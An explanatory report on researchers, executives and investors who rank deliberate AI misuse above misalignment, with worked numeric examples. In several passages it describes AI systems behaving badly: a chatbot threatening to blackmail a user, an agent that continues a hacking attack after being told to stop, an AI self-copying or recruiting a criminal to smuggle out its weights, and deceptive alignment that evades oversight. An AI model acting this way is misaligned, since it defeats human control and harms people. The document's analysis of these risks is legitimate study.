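# Researchers, developers and security experts who rank AI misuse above misalignment

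## What it means to rank misuse above misalignment

Artificial intelligence (AI) could help bring about a catastrophe through misuse or misalignment. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, such as spreading an engineered virus or cutting off a country's electricity. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that neither its developers nor its users intended.

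The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case futures, opens its *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* by noting that discussion of the very worst outcomes has focused mostly on misalignment. Some prominent people think this emphasis is wrong, including machine learning researchers who doubt that AI systems will ever "go rogue", heads of AI companies who fear biological weapons, and national security analysts. They believe misuse is a greater catastrophic danger than misalignment, a view one can call the misuse-first ranking. The ranking is hard to interpret mostly because "greater" can mean different things. Two people can accept it and still disagree about nearly every fact behind it.

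### The terms

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives an example of misuse in which a hacker uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. The hacker intends the harm, and the system does what he asks.

Misalignment covers trivial failures as well as frightening ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI system to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always in the same spot. When the researchers moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because it had learned a goal that fitted the training but differed from the intended one. In a more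 unsettling case from the same review, an early version of a leading chatbot told a user it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, though no one had designed it to do so.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from two other sources of harm. The first is mistakes, where a system causes harm because it lacks some fact about its surroundings. Their example is an AI system that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs repair. The second is "structural" harms, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. So a person who worries more about terrorists than about AI errors has not yet taken a position on misalignment.

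Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers in many countries, so that nobody could find and shut down every copy. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use its abilities that way, and people must have put it where it has the access to do so. The threatening chatbot showed a bad tendency but had neither the ability nor the access. Misalignment is therefore one possible cause of loss of control, but most misalignment doesn't lead to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the danger from misaligned systems "autonomy risks".

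A catastrophe here means deaths or damage on the scale of a great war or a pandemic, up to human extinction. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions of people, is an example. Other writers use a lower threshold. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post that sorts the ways AI could lead to disaster, catastrophic misuse includes anything that would radically worsen the course of events for the United States alone. The threshold affects the ranking, because a low one includes many attacks that would cripple a country without killing millions.

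### Four senses of "the bigger risk"

Someone who calls misuse the bigger risk may only mean that it will come sooner. The forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* argues this by comparing today's AI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. It argues that misalignment becomes a serious problem only once an AI system produces solutions too complex for people to check, while people can do deliberate harm with much simpler systems. For example, an image generator can't hide a scheme in its pictures, but a person can already do damage with it. The post grants that its argument depends on this order of events, and that its conclusion would be different if AGI appeared ready-made. Amodei also ranks AI dangers by timing, sorting them into three time horizons.

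Or the speaker may mean that misuse is more probable. That claim is incomplete without a time frame, because a danger that barely exists this year may be the more likely one over thirty years. It also leaves out severity. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, and a person can agree with that and still think misuse is the more probable catastrophe.

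A claim that misuse would do more harm than misalignment can mean two things. It can compare the damage if each disaster happened, or it can compare expected harm, which is the damage multiplied by the chance that it happens. Expected harm is more useful for most purposes, though it depends on estimates of small probabilities for events that have never occurred.

Finally, a speaker may mean that misuse deserves effort first. This is a judgement about what work would achieve, and it can differ from any judgement about the size of the risk. Shah and colleagues, for example, call structural risks "a much bigger category" than the others but leave them out of their plan, arguing that an AI developer can do little about them without new norms and institutions.

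An example with invented numbers shows how far the senses can diverge. Suppose that from now on misuse has a 1% chance each year of killing 1 million people. Misalignment cannot kill anyone in the first three years, but in each of years 4 to 10 it has a 0.2% chance of killing all 8 billion people.

The chance of getting through ten years without a misuse disaster is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90%, which leaves roughly a 10% chance of at least one. For misalignment the sum runs over seven years: 0.998 multiplied by itself seven times is about 98.6%, which leaves 1.4%. Expected deaths from misuse come to 10 × 1% × 1 million, or 100,000. From misalignment they come to 7 × 0.2% × 8 billion, or 112 million. (The exact figure is slightly lower, since everyone can die only once.)

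| Invented example, over ten years | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| First year in which it can happen | Year 1 | Year 4 |
| Chance of at least one disaster | about 10% | about 1.4% |
| Deaths in one disaster | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | about 112 million |

In the table, misuse comes sooner and is more probable than misalignment, but the harm from misalignment is more than a thousand times greater. Two people who accept every number could therefore disagree about which danger is bigger, depending on whether they rank by timing, probability or harm.

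If the example covered three years instead of ten, the answers would agree that misuse ranks higher, because misalignment could not yet cause any harm. A deadlier attack matters even more. If the yearly 1% were the chance of an engineered pandemic that killed 1 billion people, expected deaths from misuse would rise to 100 million, nearly equal to those from misalignment. Much of the disagreement over biological weapons is therefore about how many people the worst attack could kill.

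With the original numbers, the chance of a misalignment disaster over the decade would have to fall below 1 in 80,000 before misuse led on expected deaths. Thinking such a disaster merely unlikely is therefore not enough to rank misuse first on this measure. A sceptic would have to hold that it is next to impossible, that it would kill far fewer people, or that probabilities that look this invented should carry no weight. The third position is reasonable, because a figure of 0.2% a year for an event without precedent may be little better than a guess, and multiplying it by 8 billion does not make it more reliable.

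The order can reverse again if the risks are ranked by how much a given effort would reduce them. Suppose a sum of money would halve the chance of misuse but cut the chance of misalignment by only one part in 10,000, because nobody yet knows what works. Spending it on misuse would prevent 50,000 expected deaths, while spending it on misalignment would prevent about 11,000. Someone who believed this would spend the money on misuse, even though they agreed that misalignment was the larger danger. If the same sum could cut the chance of misalignment by one part in 1,000, it would be better spent on misalignment.

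### Cases that blur the line

The definitions above distinguish misuse from misalignment by who wanted the harm. Grace (2020) makes the same distinction in *Misalignment and misuse*. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome, while in misalignment the AI wanted it and its creators did not. She adds that these concepts are less helpful when thinking through a particular scenario, and several scenarios support her point.

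The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that reducing misalignment can increase the danger of misuse. They give the example of a ruler or the head of an AI company who uses AI to seize power. He would need systems that are aligned in the narrow technical sense, meaning that they try to do what their designers or users want, because he could not rely on systems with aims of their own. They think that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the danger of misuse, but that other techniques might not, and that good governance could reduce the danger from the people in charge.

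Writers disagree on how to classify a seizure of power. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm "against the intent of the developer", so a developer's own coup fits neither definition. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats concentration of power as a separate category. Gizmodo reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, listed "misuse for seizing power" alongside "misuse for destruction". This report counts a seizure of power as misuse because the person seizing power causes the harm on purpose. Someone who classifies coups separately might rank misuse below misalignment and still believe that the greatest danger comes from people using AI.

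The coup can also turn into a misalignment disaster. A usurper with few human supporters must give AI systems the work that soldiers and officials would otherwise do, which leaves few people able to check or stop those systems. If the systems turn out to have hidden aims, he has already given them much of the power they would need to take over.

A harder case involves an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Suppose a criminal orders an agent to break into one company's network. The agent does so, then breaks into the company's suppliers, which the criminal never mentioned, and continues after he tells it to stop. The attack on the company is misuse, but the attack on the suppliers is misalignment because neither the developer nor the criminal intended it. An engineer at one of the suppliers would be unable to tell whether the attack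 was misuse or misalignment.

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which drew on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo took this as a reason to drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that as AI systems become agents, people will misuse them by telling them to act on their own, and what follows will look much the same whether a human or the AI started it. The defences also overlap, since developers need much of the same machinery to monitor users for misuse and AI systems for misalignment. For example, searching a model for a hidden trigger planted by a saboteur resembles searching for circumstances in which the model would change its behaviour unprompted.

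Ngo also thought that "misuse" groups together very different people. Someone worried about terrorists with biological weapons may want to keep powerful AI models from the public, while someone worried about governments with biological weapons may want the public to have the models, since governments will have them anyway and the public could use them for defence. He proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AI systems that tries to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who in the group is in charge.

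His argument is strong as advice on defence, where one safeguard may work against both dangers. It is weaker as a reason to stop asking which danger is greater, because what to expect and whom to watch still depend on how often the harmful aim starts with a person and how often with a machine. Shah and colleagues imagine a case that starts with the machine, in which a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could deliberately instruct an AI system to escape human control, out of malice or a belief that AI systems ought to be free. That would be loss of control through misuse, so fearing a loss of control does not by itself mean that someone ranks misalignment above misuse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts dangers by who bears the main responsibility for them, likewise allows that misuse can set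 off misalignment.

People also disagree about whether recklessness counts as misuse. If a company releases a system it knows to be unreliable because a rival is about to release one, the Center on Long-Term Risk would call this misuse, because it applies the word to careless deployment as well as intended harm. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post, objects that "misuse" suggests a villain bent on destroying the world. It argues that hardly anyone wants that, while plenty of people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large gain to themselves. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to keep the word narrow. Harm that nobody intended is not misuse, however culpable the people who risked it. If the company's system then acts against everyone's intentions, the result is misalignment resulting from negligence. Someone who says that "the problem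 is humans, not AI" may mean murderers or careless executives, and the statement is relevant to the misuse-first ranking only if they mean murderers.

### Who counts as misuse-first

This report counts a person as misuse-first only if they have made a dated public statement that compares misuse with misalignment and ranks misuse higher. It should also be clear whether they mean that misuse will come sooner, is more likely, would do more harm or should be worked on first. If the statement leaves this unclear, the report should say so.

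Ranking misuse above misalignment requires comparing the two, not just naming misuse as a worry. Nearly everyone who fears misalignment also fears terrorists with AI, and a speech about biological weapons may leave out misalignment because the audience asked about that topic. Amodei's list of January 2026 includes autonomy risks and two kinds of misuse but doesn't rank them. A researcher who says that AI systems will never pursue aims of their own, and that criminals with AI are a real threat, has implicitly compared probabilities. If the same researcher thinks these criminals will do no worse than raise the rate of fraud, the comparison applies only to everyday harm, not to catastrophe.

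The date matters because AI systems have changed a great deal since 2023 and people have changed their minds along with them, so a statement shows only what someone thought at the time. The sense in which someone ranks misuse first matters because the same person can rank misuse first for the next few years and misalignment first for the damage it could do. Quoting only half of that view would misclassify the person who holds it.

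## Machine learning researchers who doubt that AI will go rogue

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest case that people who use AI are a bigger worry than AI acting on its own. They made it in a short article, *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*, which the magazine WIRED published in December 2024, and in a long essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. The two make rather different claims, and only the essay has much to do with catastrophe.

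### A forecast for one year

In *Worry About Misuse of AI, Not Superintelligence*, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the risks of AI in 2025 to arise "because of what people do with it". In late 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AGI around 2027 or 2028, and Elon Musk expected it by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people have made such predictions for over 50 years, and that most AI researchers no longer think bigger chatbots will be enough to reach AGI. They still consider advanced AI a long-term worry that researchers should study.

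This argument ranks the dangers by timing, and the harms it lists are far less severe than mass death. Two New York lawyers had to pay $5,000 for giving a court false citations. People used a Microsoft image tool to make sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, and got past its filter by misspelling her name. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that wrongly accused thousands of parents of child welfare fraud, and the prime minister and his cabinet resigned.

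The deepfakes were deliberate, but the lawyers had trusted a chatbot too much, and the Dutch officials wanted to catch real fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor call errors like the lawyers' "unintentional misuses", which include much of what other writers would call accidents. A reader could agree with the whole article and still believe that AI is more likely to kill millions of people through misalignment than through misuse.

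### Why they expect no sudden superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than any human. Narayanan and Kapoor think that the idea is incoherent as people normally describe it, and that AI will change the world slowly.

The Knight Institute essay divides progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organisations then change how they work to use them. Only the first stage can move as fast as laboratory research. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to learn to rearrange whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

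The pace is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in only a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving brings in more data and more data improves the driving, but this took over two decades because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

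All this is a good reason to expect AI to take decades to transform an economy. It doesn't rule out sudden improvements in AI systems inside a laboratory, and Narayanan and Kapoor are less certain about those. They allow that AI might one day improve its own methods without limit, but they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely, since AI developers already rely heavily on AI. They also think the speed of research matters less than people suppose, because the risks come mainly from deployment.

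That last step is doubtful, because a company can give a new system access to its own computers long before selling it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, critics who have debated both men dispute the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are speed limits on its progress.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about control, in which they accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They argue in the Knight Institute essay that power matters more, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always got power from tools. In their view, greater capability leads to loss of control only if capable systems also acquire power. People who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent that, so they try to align the systems instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the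 systems from acquiring power.

Narayanan and Kapoor would keep AI under human control with fairly ordinary engineering. Operators would give a system access only to what its task requires, audit it, monitor it while it runs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. This works only if people with AI tools can keep up with AI working alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think they can in most fields, with exceptions such as chess, where speed matters so much. They make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If the second prediction is wrong, their case for human control is much weaker, because a system might be able to persuade its overseers to remove a safeguard.

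### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

In the Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They use "speculative" in an unusual sense, to mean that the true risk may be zero and research could find out. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was already either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. The risk of nuclear war in the next decade isn't speculative in this sense, because it depends mostly on choices that nobody has made yet.

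A speculative risk can still be large under that definition. Astronomers were right to keep watching an asteroid with a 2% chance of impact. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need another argument to justify worrying less about misalignment, and they base it on how organisations adopt technology.

They start from a well-known thought experiment in which someone tells an AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it seizes all the world's resources to do so. They respond with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system that took orders so literally would fail long before anyone let it make important decisions.

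This argument is convincing for a machine that takes its instructions too literally. It is much less convincing for a system that passes all the early trials by behaving well, then pursues other aims once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to catch it lying, and rely on defences outside the system if both methods fail.

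Their confidence therefore depends on whether researchers can keep detecting deception as AI systems get better at it. The critics at the AI Futures Project reject the claim that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it without aligning it. They also object to labeling some risks "speculative" and then giving them low priority.

Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to compare misuse and misalignment by expected harm. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record and no precise model. The two argue in the Knight Institute essay that forecasters' figures are personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. The same doubt applies to AI-assisted terrorism, so they can't claim that misuse would kill more people on average. They can still say that terrorists and hackers certainly exist, while the danger of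 an AI takeover may turn out to be zero.

### Where they put the defences against misuse

AI companies try to prevent misuse mainly by training models to refuse harmful requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can never be the main defence, because whether a request is harmful often depends on facts the model doesn't have. Their Knight Institute essay gives the example of a criminal who wants to deceive a company's employee by email and asks a model to write a persuasive message. The model has no information about whether the message is for marketing or fraud.

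They would put the main defences "downstream", where an attack reaches its target. Email filters, browser protections and staff training work against fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. The equivalent for biological weapons is to restrict dangerous materials and equipment and to screen orders for them.

They conclude from this that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, though they accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for chatbots. This is sound as a point about defence, because a supplier who checks customers properly will stop a terrorist with or without a chatbot. But it is an odd way to assign the danger to its causes. If AI made a successful attack twice as likely, half of the resulting danger would come from AI.

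They don't put misuse first either. If AI is a normal technology, they argue, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than any of the catastrophic risks. They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate treatment. That is a large omission in any account of how people might do harm with AI. A 2023 essay in the magazine Noema had warned that fear of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from more pressing risks, including military misuse.

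Narayanan and Kapoor still rank misuse above misalignment. Comparing the two dangers directly, they are more worried about people who use AI for their own ends, including terrorists and states at cyberwar, than about an uncontrollable superintelligence. They think the danger from people has a firmer basis and should shape policy first, but they don't claim that it would kill more people.

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is "normal". He accepted their account of slow economic change but not their relative calm about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute. They said their argument about slow adoption had always been about jobs and not misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise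 a company before doing harm. The danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

They find some hope in the history of computer security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a while 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Software makers responded with better browsers, faster fixes and rewards for people who reported flaws, without anyone having to restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years and have become standard tools of defence.

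Their tone changed a little between the two essays. In 2025 they wrote that automated flaw-finding tends to favour defenders. In the Knight Institute reply of 2026 they still wanted to rely on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but they warned that AI might upset the balance between attack and defence again and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk. They also called governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". Their optimism about misuse therefore depends on public spending that has mostly not happened, and their own reasoning implies that attacks could become much worse without it.

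### How a mediocre AI could be dangerous

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a reason to fear AI even if it remains limited in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in late March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He argued that the damage a person can do depends less on intelligence than on power, which often comes down to access. For example, he wrote, one idiot with the nuclear codes could in principle destroy the world.

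Marcus worried about what he called mediocre AI, meaning unreliable systems that huge numbers of people use and that have more and more access to other software. One company had just raised $350 million to let language models operate practically any program. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had warned the same week that chatbots could help criminals commit fraud and might help terrorists gather information. Marcus went further, suggesting that terrorists with language models, perhaps helped by mass propaganda, might bring about a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19.

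The WIRED article never makes this claim about catastrophe. Marcus describes the beginning and end of the chain of events but leaves out most of the middle. He admitted that nobody knew how likely any of it was, and said the 1% figure he had posted on Twitter was just a thought experiment.

Marcus told readers to stop worrying only about robots taking over the world and to think much more about criminals and terrorists, but he declined to rank these dangers. When a Google researcher asked where AI belonged in a list of the world's dangers, he called the question "a bit of a red-herring". He pointed out that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, and that this is no reason to stop working on sepsis. He also refused to choose between present risks and those of future machines that might be harder to control. Judging by this essay, he doesn't rank misuse above misalignment, though he thought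 misuse was the nearer danger.

His argument about access is also a reason to fear misalignment. If a fool with launch codes is dangerous, so is a mediocre AI system with launch codes, even if nobody wants it to do harm.

### LeCun and Ng

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. That June, Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun considered an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". LeCun told the BBC that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

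LeCun explained his reasoning to the journalist Perrigo in the interview *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*. He argued that the drive to dominate belongs to social species, and that orangutans, which are clever but not social, don't have it. In his view, people will set the goals of AI systems, and nobody would build or buy one with a drive to dominate. But the paperclip machine has no such drive either. It takes control because control helps it make paperclips, and LeCun's point about orangutans doesn't address that possibility.

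LeCun was nearly as relaxed about misuse. In September 2023, he told the Senate's intelligence committee that people would use AI for good and bad ends, as they have used every technology, and gave phishing scams and misinformation as examples of the bad (*Testimony of Yann LeCun*, 2023). When Perrigo asked about a person who deliberately gives an AI system the goal of domination, LeCun answered that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", and compared the good AI to the police or an army. The comparison suits cyberattacks, where one program can block another, more than epidemics, because a better AI system can't recall a virus that is already spreading.

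In October 2023, LeCun used the word "catastrophe" to describe a future in which a few companies control AI, as Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reported. He rejects the idea that either rogue AI or misuse will cause a catastrophe, so he does not belong among those who rank misuse above misalignment.

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, is a more borderline case. In October 2023 he wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch* (2023), that he had asked people who feared human extinction how they thought it could happen. They worried about things like a bad actor making a bioweapon with AI, or an AI system wiping people out inadvertently. Ng thought that sensational claims about extinction would themselves do serious harm. That December, in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight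 Forum* (2023) for a session on doomsday scenarios, he wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe".

A week after the forum, he did compare the two dangers in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He had given GPT-4 access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and reminded it that humans cause most of them. GPT-4 never used the command, however he phrased the request, and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. He concluded that the chance of a misaligned AI wiping out humanity by accident seemed "vanishingly small". He wrote that the main doomsday risk deserving more study was a malevolent person, group or state deliberately using AI to do harm.

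The experiment is weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. It tested whether one model from 2023 would take a goal absurdly literally when the disastrous option was in plain view, and it could not have shown whether the model had a hidden aim.

Ng then used Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to argue that the misuse risk was probably modest too. If a tool speeds up one part of a job, the remaining parts limit the total gain. Suppose AI instantly did a step that made up 10% of the work of a biological attack. The other 90% would remain, so the whole job would go only about 1.1 times as fast. Ng had seen no evidence that AI would greatly speed up the whole process.

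The law is correct about effort, but the chance of success can behave quite differently. In an invented project with five steps, an amateur has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps and a 5% chance of completing the fifth. The chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 3%. If AI raises the chance on the fifth step to 50%, the overall chance rises to about 33%. A tool that saves only a tenth of the work could therefore make success ten times as likely, if it helps with the step where most people fail.

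Ng's letter of December 2023 counts as a misuse-first statement because he compares misuse with misalignment and ranks misuse higher, both in probability and as a subject for study, though he rates both low. In a later letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he described takeover scenarios as closer to science fiction than to science. That letter probably dates from 2024, since it refers to the previous year's Halloween issue, whose theme matches that of the 2023 issue. Ng belongs in this group only in the narrow sense that he thinks a catastrophe from misuse is unlikely, but less so than one from misalignment.

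It is less clear whether two other well-known sceptics count as misuse-first. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell joined LeCun in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 to oppose the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, but someone who holds that position could rank lesser catastrophes in any order. Oren Etzioni, who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, founded an organisation in 2024 to detect political deepfakes, which shows concern about a kind of misuse that is not catastrophic.

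### An investor's version

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, is a technology investor and not a machine learning researcher, but he contrasted rogue machines with bad people more bluntly than any of the researchers did. In a June 2023 essay, he dismissed four fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, and cause crippling inequality. Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023) includes a passage in which he agrees with a fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He wrote that AI would "no question" make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments.

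He didn't think this justified a ban. He considered it too late to keep AI from bad people because, unlike plutonium, it consists of mathematics and code that anyone can find. Later that month he told Fortune (2023) that a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington and Brussels.

Andreessen clearly thinks misuse is more likely to cause harm than rogue AI, since he regards harm from misuse as certain and rogue AI as unreal. He is much less clear about how much harm misuse would do. His statement would be true whether terrorists could do slightly more damage than before or vastly more. His firm also stands to gain if governments leave AI alone. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it gave him a reason to accept the risk he could compare to fire and rocks and to reject the risks that might call for stricter control.

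### Whether doubt about rogue AI makes misuse catastrophic

Doubts about rogue AI may also be reasons to doubt that misuse would be catastrophic. If AI systems are too unreliable and too ignorant of practical work to take over the world, they should also be poor assistants for a terrorist. LeCun is consistent because he isn't alarmed about either danger. Someone who is alarmed about misuse but not rogue AI has to explain why the same limits don't protect people from both.

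A person can rank misuse above misalignment while thinking that neither is likely to cause a catastrophe, as Ng does. This answers only a small part of the objection, because it defends the ranking but gives no reason to treat misuse as a catastrophic danger.

A limited AI system could contribute to a disaster that it could never cause alone, because a human attacker can supply what it lacks. The attacker already wants to do harm and may already have money, materials or access, so the system only has to help with the parts he can't manage. This is roughly Marcus's argument.

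Narayanan and Kapoor's concession of May 2026 suggests another answer. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly because errors have serious consequences for them, whereas many attackers lose little when they fail. If a system writes a convincing fraudulent email only one time in ten, a criminal who sends thousands of them may still profit. This difference matters most for cheap attacks that people can repeat, such as fraud and some kinds of hacking. The argument is weakest for biological attacks, which could kill the most people, because they are slow and expensive and every failed attempt gives the police another chance to notice.

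The same answer is also a problem for anyone who uses it to rank misuse first, because a misaligned AI system that already had access to important computers wouldn't have to wait for slow adoption either. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that organisations grant such access only after long trials, and that the defences they recommend against human attackers would also work against a misaligned system. But if companies instead give AI systems wide access early to save time, slow adoption offers little protection against misuse or misalignment.

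## AI company leaders and the fear of biological weapons

The heads of AI companies who warn about misuse see the technology very differently from Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect it to change the world slowly and to stay under human control. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could be a year or two away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI around 2030. Both men also think people could lose control of such systems, so they can't rank misuse first simply by dismissing misalignment. Amodei has come closer than Hassabis to ranking misuse first, mostly in his statements about biological weapons.

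### Amodei's forecast to the Senate

On 25 July 2023, Amodei testified to a Senate subcommittee about how to regulate AI. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he grouped the risks by when he expected them to arrive. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and privacy breaches, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science for people to use them for "large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would come as systems became able to act on their own, and at the extreme included a threat to all of humanity.

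He wanted the senators to concentrate on medium-term risks, which he told them presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). He asked for a law requiring new AI models to pass safety tests before release, and he wanted the tests to cover national security first, including the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials.

The date came from an extrapolation. Amodei said that one could roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used in training, their speed, and the effectiveness of the training methods. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and methods became about twice as efficient each year. Together these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or at least 32 times over two years and up to 8,000 times over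 three.

He combined this trend with a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help with the hardest parts of making a biological weapon, which require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. The AI systems of 2023 could supply some of it, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that the systems of two or three years later would supply all of it, unless developers added safeguards. But he told the hearing that AI could not yet help anyone build a biological weapon, as The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported.

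The extrapolation is the weakest part of the testimony. The growth rates measure what goes into an AI system, and it is hard to infer from them how much the system would help an amateur in a laboratory. Amodei described the biology study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. Secrecy is sensible for a study of weapons, but it left the public to take his word for both the starting point and the trend. The three-year period he gave ended in July 2026.

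Amodei told the senators that the long-term risks might sound like science fiction but were "at least potentially real". He had signed a public statement that humanity should not neglect them. But he thought they were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, and that working on nearer dangers would be good practice.

In 2023 Amodei ranked misuse first by timing and as a subject for policy, but not by harm, since the worst case he mentioned was a long-term threat to everyone. He added that people might also misuse the highly autonomous systems of the future, so he wasn't dividing the dangers strictly into misuse and misalignment.

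Amodei spent most of his time at the hearing on what people might do with AI, and senators' concern about terrorists doesn't explain much of that choice. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had opened the hearing by saying that the people he met were gripped by the "science fiction image" of a device out of control, so Amodei could have talked about little else.

### Bringing ability and motive together

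Amodei made the full argument two and a half years later in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay about the dangers of very capable AI. He imagines that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. For the argument about biological weapons, he supposes that these geniuses follow instructions and that anyone can rent one.

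Amodei begins by noting that killing many people takes both motive and ability. A disturbed loner may want to kill, and can carry out a school shooting, but probably can't start a plague. Someone who could start one is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a stable personality. Such a person has a lot to lose and seldom wants to kill strangers. Amodei suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated, which would make people with both rarer than if the two were unrelated. There have been exceptions, such as the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, but he did not use a contagious disease.

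One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which suggests that ability and motive go together. Amodei answers in a footnote that this is to be expected if a successful attack takes a lot of skill, because people without the skill never appear in the record.

Some invented numbers make his answer clearer. Suppose a country has 10,000 people with the skill to start a plague, and one in a million such people wants to. It also has 100 million adults without the skill, and one in 100,000 of them wants to. About 1,000 people would then have the motive alone, but the expected number with both skill and motive would be 0.01, so the country would probably have none. Anyone who did manage an attack would be highly educated, even though the wish to kill is ten times as common among the unskilled. If AI gave everybody the skill, the expected number of possible attackers would rise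 from 0.01 to about 1,000.

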